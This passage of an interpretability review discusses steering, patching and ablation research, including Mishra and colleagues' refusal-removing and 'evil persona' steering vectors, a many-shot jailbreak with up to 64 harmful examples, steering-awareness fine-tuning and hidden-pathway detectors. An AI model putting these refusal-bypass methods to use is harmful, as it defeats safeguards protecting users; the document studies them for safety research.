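- **Difference-of-means vectors.** The vector depends on the same weights as the activations, so it could conceivably always equal the difference between the two prompts' activations. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which it doesn't. In the simplest case they switch off every block, so that an activation depends only on its position, and give two positions independent vectors. This version requires at least two prompts in each group, with some variation in their lengths and tokens.
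- **Adversarial vectors.** Anyone can force a match at one position by choosing the difference between two activations as the vector. But if the same vector is also added at the next position, the activations there almost surely differ.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that produce the same activations as steering in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested one vector that stops the model refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the prompt every time from ordinary activations, but found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered, with any model or prompt.

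Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt exactly, and otherwise returned one that differed only slightly. The unsteered model responded to these reconstructed prompts in its usual way. Increasing the steering strength didn't make the activations match other tokens either. The researchers take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in ways no other prompt can imitate.

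The search is too narrow to establish that. It assumes a prompt of the same length and chooses one token at a time. Because an activation depends strongly on the token at its own position, the original token could be the nearest choice at every position even if a differently worded prompt came closer overall.

To allow longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with steered answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing. But its activations on the request and answer were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal by different means.

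Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. A long series of examples changes the later activations whatever the examples contain, so the result needs a comparison with harmless examples of similar length. The behaviour was also less similar than the success rate suggests, because the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. For example, when asked for a program to break into a secure network, Llama with 64 examples described a social media program to promote a secure network.

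Other attempts failed too, including a prompt optimiser and trained input vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. When the researchers showed the Llama model a steered answer and asked it to copy the text, it did so word for word, but its activations differed from the steered ones.

Bigelow and colleagues proposed that steering and examples both update a model's beliefs, with steering changing its prior expectations and examples adding evidence. Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples lead to different internal states. However, different states can have the same effect on the output, so this difference doesn't refute the proposal as an account of behaviour.

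### Exact and approximate matches

The theorem covers harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. Prompts produce only separate points in a continuous space, so almost any shift, even one that changes a single value by a billionth, leads to a point that no prompt produces. This holds for both α = 0.001 and α = 200, although the first may not change the output and the second can make it independent of the prompt. The theorem therefore can't explain why strong steering causes incoherence.

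It also doesn't show whether a steered state is misleading. Neither B₁ + δ nor B₂ + δ is a natural state, but only B₁ + δ relies on a hidden pathway. The copying experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that different activations can produce the same text. Their claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is therefore too strong, unless behaviour means the internal states.

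It would be more useful to know how far the steered state is from the nearest state a prompt can produce, and how much that difference affects the output. If a prompt produces a state within distance ε of the steered state, and the later computation changes by at most K per unit of distance between the two states, then the outputs differ by at most Kε. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

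They also leave open what happens when computers round activations. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to one of them leaves it unchanged. A weak enough steering vector may therefore leave the state exactly as the prompt produced it. Useful vectors are much stronger than this, and the search also failed on a version of Llama with weights rounded to four bits.

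For safety tests, Mishra and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that successful steering doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. This is right, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, because a prompt may lead to the same harmful answer through a different state. In their tests, a simple text attack worked almost as well as steering on several models. One model with additional safety training resisted that attack but still failed under steering, so they recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

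## How later layers compensate for an intervention or notice it

Patching, ablation and steering change the activations at one location, but every later layer computes from the changed state. Later layers may compensate for the change or reduce its effect, and some models can report that it took place. The output alone may therefore not reliably show what the original activation does in an ordinary run.

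### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit of the model's preferred answer is also a sum of their contributions, as long as the final rescaling stays fixed. A component's contribution to the logit is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates it and lets every later layer recompute. If the later layers didn't respond to the ablation, the logit would fall by the direct effect.

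In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the total and direct effects of every layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also damage the later layers that depend on it.

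The later layers were compensating. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the researchers removed the attention layer that promoted that answer.

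At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 2 logits would seem to contribute only about 0.6. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from feed-forward blocks, whereas attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated.

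Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### When an ablation has no effect

McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show that an ablation can have no effect for two reasons. In this network, one component passes on the input u as x, and a later component adds f, so the output is x + f.

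Suppose the later component always cancels x, so f = −x. If u = 3, the output is 3 − 3 = 0, and it is still 0 after a researcher sets x to zero. Now suppose the later component is a backup, which adds nothing when x equals u and adds u otherwise. The output is 3 + 0 = 3 before the ablation and 0 + 3 = 3 after it.

Ablating x makes it look unimportant in both networks. This is correct for the cancelling network, where x makes no difference to the output on any input. It is wrong for the network with a backup, because x supplies the whole output on ordinary inputs and the backup is a hidden pathway that operates only because of the ablation.

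In real models, later layers can partly compensate for a removed component in two ways. In the first, a later block already offsets some of the component's effect in the ordinary run. If the component adds 1 to a logit and the block responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the component lowers the logit by only 0.3. This is a fair measure of the component's overall contribution, which the direct effect of 1 would exaggerate. In the second, another head starts doing the component's work only after the removal, so the small change in the output is little evidence of what the component does in the ordinary run. Researchers have to check which later components changed to tell the two cases apart.

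### Repair in single attention heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on general text instead of a single task, and removed individual heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

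Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded a removed head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of the repair does not involve any component taking over. The rescaling before the unembedding divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks the remaining signals less. If the factor becomes S′ and no other component changes, then

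change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 8, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 8 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.35. The 2 per cent difference in scale makes up for 0.15 of the lost 0.5, or 30 per cent. Rushing and Nanda also found that scaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

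The result also depends on the ablation value. With zero ablation of one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on all of the tokens where the head mattered most. With resampling, the figure was about 91 per cent. Zero ablation of another head could even raise the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed, and warn that other apparent repairs may also be side effects of off-distribution states.

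They traced part of the remaining repair to small numbers of neurons in the last feed-forward block. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair. Researchers therefore can't remove self-repair by switching off one fixed set of neurons.

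In the task about Mary and John, some heads, called backup heads, copy the right name only after a researcher removes the heads that usually do so. Rushing and Nanda point out that backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text, so they are not always a hidden pathway and the intervention makes them do something they already do elsewhere. It would still be wrong to claim that the unmodified model uses them to answer this prompt.

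Researchers looking for circuits can often tolerate partial repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. They are most likely to miss components near the cut-off. Backups are also hard to find by removing components one at a time, since a backup contributes little while the main head is working. This helps explain why single ablations ranked such heads poorly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

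### Changes that later layers absorb

Later layers can also reduce the effect of an intervention that doesn't remove anything. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took activations just after the first layer and moved them gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on another. The output stayed almost the same for much of the way, then changed quickly. Within such a stable region, small changes to the activation have little effect. Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Prompts with different meanings tended to lie in different regions.

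The computation could change even when the output did not. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary between regions, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the feed-forward blocks switched sign along it.

Rotating an activation by the same amount affects later layers more in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards various directions and measured how far the state near the end of the model moved. They kept each activation's length constant, so the results depend on direction, not length. Some of the directions were chosen to be meaningful, including differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards a direction for gender or wealth moved the later state more than rotating equally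 far towards a random direction. Measured by changes in the output probabilities, sensitivity varied across all the directions by a factor of up to about 70.

They also compared pure directions with mixtures of two. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which each direction alone produces a chosen response, and let α be the angle needed for a mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ. They fitted

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

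A mixture is as effective as a pure direction when p is 2, after allowing for the model's sensitivity to each, but needs a larger angle when p is larger. The median p was 2.30 for differences between matched prompts and 2.19 for common features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The result for matched prompts held in six models.

The difference is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin α = √2 × 2^(−1/p) × sin α₁. With p = 2.3, the sine of the angle must be about 5 per cent larger than for either direction alone. The true difference may be larger if the chosen directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the sine had to be 12 to 15 per cent larger.

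Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the plateaus come from error correction. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and later layers need to suppress the interference without suppressing the features. They acknowledge that the plateaus could instead come from general robustness learned in training, or from later layers moving activations back towards the natural distribution.

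Under any of these explanations, the model may still use a direction even if it absorbs a small push along it, because a larger push might cross the boundary. As with a behavioural null space, a change that is harmless at one strength may not be harmless at a higher one.

Absorption also weakens a common control, in which researchers compare an intervention with a random change of the same size. Random changes tend to have small effects, so an intervention can easily have a larger one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an example. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions more than a random change of equal size. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually damaging compared with more realistic changes.

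### Models trained to report steering

An intervention may also affect a model's reports about its own state. Researchers say that a model detects steering if it reliably reports an injected vector and doesn't report one when none was injected. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation on neutral words from the activation on a prompt such as "Tell me about London". They added these vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model and trained the model to name the concept. Other training examples had a random vector, no vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept.

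On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named the right concept in 71.2 per cent. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none. Detection had a threshold, as expected from the stable regions. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at strengths below 1 and above 90 per cent by a strength of 2.

Detection did not help the models resist steering. The researchers steered five of the models, at six strengths, towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table compares each model before and after the detection training.

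| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Wrong answer before | Wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering produced the targeted wrong answer more often in every model after training, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent responses did not count as successes. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and tended to give the wrong answer.

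Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection training may increase susceptibility, because the largest rise was in Gemma, which they describe as the strongest detector. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma and had a much smaller rise, and Qwen 2.5 7B had the smallest rise despite detecting 85.5 per cent. General damage from fine-tuning is at least as plausible an explanation. After fine-tuning, Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent before any steering.

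The models had not learned to recognise unnatural states in general. When the researchers computed vectors by other methods, Gemma detected between 64 and 96 per cent of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, but at most 9 per cent of those with a similarity below 0.3, even though all the vectors had the same length. Its failure to report random vectors is weaker evidence of this, because the training had included random vectors as a contrast to concepts.

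In Gemma, vectors for different concepts turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the later layers. Their average similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the researchers injected them, to about 0.75 at layer 41. A linear formula could predict the change at layer 41 from the injected vector. Adding this predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a 0.50 probability of a report, the same as ordinary steering. Adding the original vector there gave 0.33. The model without fine-tuning transformed the vectors in a similar way, so fine-tuning seems to have linked reporting to a computation the model already performed.

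A steered run can contain a signal that an injection took place, as well as the injected concept. The output may depend on both, which is the main difficulty these results raise for inferring how an ordinary run works. These experiments show that a model can learn to use the injection signal in its answers, which matters for audits that assume a steered model behaves as if there had been no injection. They don't show that models without this training use the signal, since the original models detected at most 8.1 per cent of injections.

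### Concept injection and its alternative explanations

Other experiments use models that weren't specially trained to detect interventions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began these experiments in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). A researcher adds the vector for a concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can check the answer against the model's internal state, which they can't do in an ordinary conversation.

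*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that models sometimes noticed and named a concept injected into their activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. *Introspection or entropy* puts the two models' success rate at about 20 per cent at the best layer and injection strength.

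Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7 per cent, and neither reported an injection when there was none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection with no false reports. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as its trained assistant character, so they attribute it largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

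Even if a model makes no false reports on unmodified runs, the injection might push it towards "yes" whatever the question. Damage from the injection could make a confident "no" less confident, and unmodified runs would not show this. The right control is to inject the same vector and ask an unrelated factual question whose answer is "no". *Introspection or entropy* ran this control on open models and found that injection also moved their answers to the factual questions towards "yes".

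Asking a question that isn't answered by yes or no avoids the bias. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a test that asks the model which of five sentences received the injection. A general push towards "yes" would not help the model choose the right sentence. Accuracy on this test grew with model size.

The model's ability to name the concept has a separate explanation, which is that a vector for oceans makes the word *ocean* more likely in any answer, including a guess about an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald found that detecting an injection and naming its concept depended on different processes. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* required the model to do both in the same answer and found no effect. Lederman and Mahowald's figure of 31.7 per cent for the same model counted detection alone, so the two results don't contradict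 each other.

The model might also infer the injection from its own words. If the vector stays active while the model writes, the concept can appear in the first few words, and the rest of the answer can then refer to it. In a reply to *Introspection or entropy*, a researcher from another group explains that their own experiments avoid this by steering only an earlier part of the conversation and switching the vector off before the model reads the question. Any later effect must then come from the stored activations of the earlier part. The vector no longer directly pushes the model to name the concept, although the stored activations may still bias the answer in other ways.

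These alternatives are examples of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, where an intervention causes an accurate self-report by a route that does not include the state the report describes. This is wrong-mechanism success with a self-report as the predicted output.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year of these experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 to test how much of the apparent introspection had other explanations. The results were messy, but other factors accounted for much of it. Shiller also examined how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, which could hide a real ability. This doesn't settle the question because outsiders cannot run these tests on the internal activations of the most capable models. Shiller argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models differ from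 open ones.

The alternatives don't make an intervention any safer to interpret. If injecting a vector for oceans moves unrelated answers towards "yes", the injection does more than add the idea of oceans, whether or not the model notices it. A researcher who steers a model and then asks it a yes-or-no question could mistake that shift for an effect of the concept.

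## Testing whether an intervention used the model's own mechanism

In the small network with hidden units u₁, u₂ and u₃, we knew every natural state, and u₃ was inactive in all of them. We could therefore easily tell that the flip of B₁ + δ was a wrong-mechanism success, meaning that it gave the predicted answer only because of a hidden pathway. In a real language model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism, so researchers have no correct answers against which to check a detector of wrong-mechanism successes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled method for classifying harmful divergence.

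Researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection have a similar problem, which is to recognise when a model produces its output by an abnormal internal process, though without any intervention. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate whether the model's output on a new input depends on its parameters in the same way as on a trusted set of inputs, where the model behaves normally. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors and found that some worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

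For interventions, Liu and Chen get round the lack of correct answers by adding hidden pathways to real models themselves.

### Pathways that the benchmark prompts never activate

The experiments used four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both main tasks, the model chooses between two words. One task tests subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the model chooses between *he* and *she* after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". The experiments included only pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1.

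Each intervention changes the residual stream at one layer, at either the subject or the final token. The planted pathway is two or four layers later, in the feed-forward block at the final token. Each planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x̃ − b)

where x̃ is the block's input after rescaling, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the largest value that u · x̃ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. It becomes active only when something pushes x̃ further along u than any benchmark prompt does.

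Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half of them use directions in which x̃ varies a lot, so an intervention can activate them by overshooting an ordinary change. The other half use directions in which x̃ hardly varies, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. When x̃ overshoots by one standard deviation, a unit moves the logit difference by about 3. The four families of pathway differ in where the units send their output:

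- **Silent** pathways consist of new units that act directly on the output logits.
- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the same drive over 64 such neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one to the range of values it has on the benchmark prompts.

In the first three families, individual units take values they don't take on the benchmark prompts. In an in-range pathway, only the combination of values is unusual. This also happens in the small network, where copying h₂ from A₂ into B₂ gives (0, 1, 1, 1), which changes the answer to A with u₁ at 0.25 and u₂ at 0.5. Each unit has that value in one natural class-A state, but no natural state has both values.

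### Two labels and six kinds of intervention

Liu and Chen can switch the planted pathways off, so they know what each intervention would have done without those pathways. Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of the new answer, and 1.5 with the pathways off. The pathways supply 2.5 of the 4, which is more than half, so the intervention counts as pathway-dominated, even though it would have succeeded without them. If the logit difference were −1 with the pathways off, the model would return to its old answer, and the intervention would count as a wrong-mechanism success. Every wrong-mechanism success is also pathway-dominated, but the reverse is often false.

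They tried 1,500 interventions on each configuration, which is one combination of model, task, location, pathway and random seed. The interventions were of six kinds:

- whole-state patching
- adding the difference between the two class averages, multiplied by up to 5
- DAS trained on the unmodified model, with the change multiplied by between 0.2 and 4
- the same DAS direction mixed with a random natural direction
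- DAS trained on the model with the planted pathways
- restricted DAS, also trained with the pathways, which may not use the 32 directions of greatest variation or the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model.

Restricted DAS is designed to catch interventions that succeed without using the model's own mechanism. It excludes certain directions, and if those directions carry all of the genuine information, any success must come from somewhere else. There were 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions in total.

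### Detectors that look at the altered activation

The simplest detectors measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones at the same location. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average natural activation, with more weight given to directions in which natural activations vary little. Local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted to a group of neighbouring natural activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) fits this surface by finding the directions in which those activations vary most.

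Grant and colleagues proposed a test that also considers the effect on the output, for cases where a change counts as harmless only if it is in the behavioural null space:

1. Fit a flat surface to the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the altered state.
2. Project the altered state onto the surface, and call the difference between the two v.
3. Add v to natural states from a wider range of contexts, and record the largest change in the output.
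4. Call v harmless if that change is within a chosen tolerance, and harmful otherwise.

In the small network, the surface is the line through A₁ and A₂, and v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B₁ + δ and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B₂ + δ. Adding the first v to the four natural states changes the score by at most 0.5, through u₃. Adding the second changes it by at most 0.25, through u₁. By this test, the flip that uses the hidden pathway is therefore worse, but both flips count as harmful at any tolerance below 0.25. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is only approximate, especially where dormant changes are likely.

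### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose a test that examines the computation after the intervention, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). For each of the two answers, they record the range of every later feed-forward neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent of values at each end. They then repeat the intervention, but force each of those neurons into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. They do this one layer at a time, so that each layer responds to the clamped values before it. The score is

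HPC = max(0, s(LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD(x)|

where LD is the logit difference after the intervention, s is its sign, LD_clamped is the logit difference with clamping, and the median is over the benchmark prompts. If clamping lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 and the median is 5, HPC is 0.6. No labels are needed for this, only the model and a set of natural prompts.

In the small network, natural class-A states have u₁ between 0 and 0.25, u₂ between 0 and 0.5, and u₃ at 0. Clamping to these ranges lowers the score of B₁ + δ from 0.5 to 0, which removes the flip. It leaves B₂ + δ unchanged, because u₁ is within its range. A change in the null space does not change the later neurons, so its HPC is zero.

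HPC has four variants:

- **HPC-S** clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of natural runs with the same answer.
- **HPC-L** clamps every later neuron to its range.
- **HPC-PCA** first projects each layer's neuron values onto the main directions of variation in natural runs with the same answer, then clamps them.
- **HPC-Loc** does the same using only the 30 nearest natural runs.

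The last two can detect some unnatural combinations. For the state (0, 1, 1, 1), clamping alone changes nothing. The hidden values of A₁ and A₂ define a line. The point on it nearest to the patched values has u₁ = 0.05 and u₂ = 0.4, so projecting onto the line lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.45.

For comparison, Liu and Chen also measured how far the later neurons were from their natural values, without clamping anything.

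### Scores among successful interventions

They scored each detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 2 and 5 and two genuine successes score 1 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give genuine successes higher scores than wrong-mechanism ones.

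The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks. The middle column covers silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Detector | Single units out of range | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Null-space test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
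| Distance of later neurons | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC-S | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC-L | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC-PCA | 0.82–1.00 | 0.55–0.92 |
| HPC-Loc | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances performed below chance for every model and every family of pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that when a pathway favours the new answer, a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to produce that answer, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. Wrong-mechanism successes would then be closer to the natural states than genuine ones are.

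Restricting the comparison to successful interventions makes a large difference. When failures were included, local-PCA distance scored 0.65 to 0.84 at detecting pathway-dominated interventions for the first three families. A researcher who validated a distance measure that way could easily trust it too much. We also can't simply treat short distances as suspicious, because the same measure was slightly above chance among successes on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B.

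Some tools use distance from the model's natural states to decide which results need checking. They can miss an intervention that stays close to those states but succeeds through the wrong mechanism. The library *reward-lens*, for example, would not flag such a result.

Distance measures also produce false positives. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90 per cent of the harmful cases. At those thresholds, the three distance measures flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless changes in the null space, while the null-space test flagged 4 per cent and HPC flagged none.

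In the language models, HPC-L was the most reliable detector when single units left their natural range. HPC-S did much worse on hijack and distributed pathways, because those use neurons that are often active in ordinary runs. For silent pathways, Liu and Chen define the label by switching the pathway off. Clamping does almost the same thing, so they treat the high scores there only as a sanity check.

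### When only the combination is unnatural

In-range pathways are a harder test, because clamping each neuron to its range barely affects them.

| Model | Task | HPC-L | HPC-PCA | HPC-Loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronoun | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
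| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On the three larger models, HPC-L scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Projection raised the scores in every row for these models. With HPC-Loc, they rose to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector was reliably better than chance. That row is also the least certain of the larger models' results, because only 6 of its 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

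These figures are averages over configurations, and some depend on the averaging method. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, HPC-L scored 0.68 to 0.77 on the first three families for GPT-2's pronoun task, down from 0.83 to 0.87 when averaged over configurations. Pooling gives more weight to configurations with many wrong-mechanism successes. It also compares ranks from different configurations, which lowers the score if such successes are much more common in some than in others.

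Results from single configurations are even less reliable. When one GPT-2 configuration was repeated on another graphics processor with the same code and seed, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. The null-space test's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and HPC-L's from 0.86 to 0.76. But the main comparison was stable across the three seeds for the larger models. In every seed, HPC-L's average on the first three families was at least 0.26 higher than local-PCA distance's.

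### How often DAS used the planted pathways

The benchmark also tests DAS with a hidden pathway available, and the table gives the results for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. "Through pathways" is the share of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Task | DAS: through pathways | Restricted DAS: success rate | Restricted DAS: through pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronoun | 90–95% | 12–26% | 100% |
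| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0–7% | 2–3% | 45–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 81–91% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 17–26% | 16–24% | 21–25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 86–97% | 15–18% | 92–98% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 46–47% | 22–24% | 50–51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 95–100% | 8–10% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 47–76% | 8–10% | 100% |

In every model, most of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended on the planted pathways. The share was lower on the agreement task, and almost zero in GPT-2, probably because the natural signal for grammatical number is strong and a shortcut would have helped DAS less. DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6 to 25 per cent of its successes on pronouns and 7 to 38 per cent on agreement.

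A DAS direction trained without the pathways present can still activate the wrong mechanism if it is scaled up. Directions from the unmodified models activated the pathways when the researchers applied them at up to four times their normal strength. On the pronoun task, 31 to 77 per cent of the resulting successes were pathway-dominated.

Restricted DAS reproduces the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because it succeeds even without the directions that should carry the information. But for agreement in the Pythia models, at least half of its successes were not pathway-dominated. Excluding 32 directions had evidently not removed all the genuine information about number, so a success of restricted DAS does not prove that there is a hidden pathway.

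These rates don't measure how common hidden pathways are, because Liu and Chen made the planted units affect the answer strongly enough that DAS would tend to use them. The results show that DAS will use such a shortcut if the model contains one, and that adding a training penalty for unnatural later activity can partly prevent this.

### Looking for the same signs in unmodified models

They ran the same interventions on the unmodified models to find out whether this happens without planting. They also tested every model except Pythia-1.4B on IOI, the task about Mary and John. They looked for successes with an HPC-L above 1, which means that clamping removes more than a typical natural logit difference. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with a random direction, the share of such successes was at most 0.8 per cent in any model and task.

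Restricted DAS seemed more likely to reveal a problem. It succeeded on at most 8.7 per cent of examples on average when the 32 directions of greatest variation were excluded. It succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples in Pythia-6.9B when only one of those directions was excluded, along with the direction that ordinary DAS found. Yet none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC-L above 1. The simplest explanation is again that the genuine information extends beyond the excluded directions.

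Makelov et al. and Wu et al. disagree about how common such illusions are. Liu and Chen's result doesn't settle the dispute, because they intervened on the residual stream and the disputed directions were inside feed-forward blocks.

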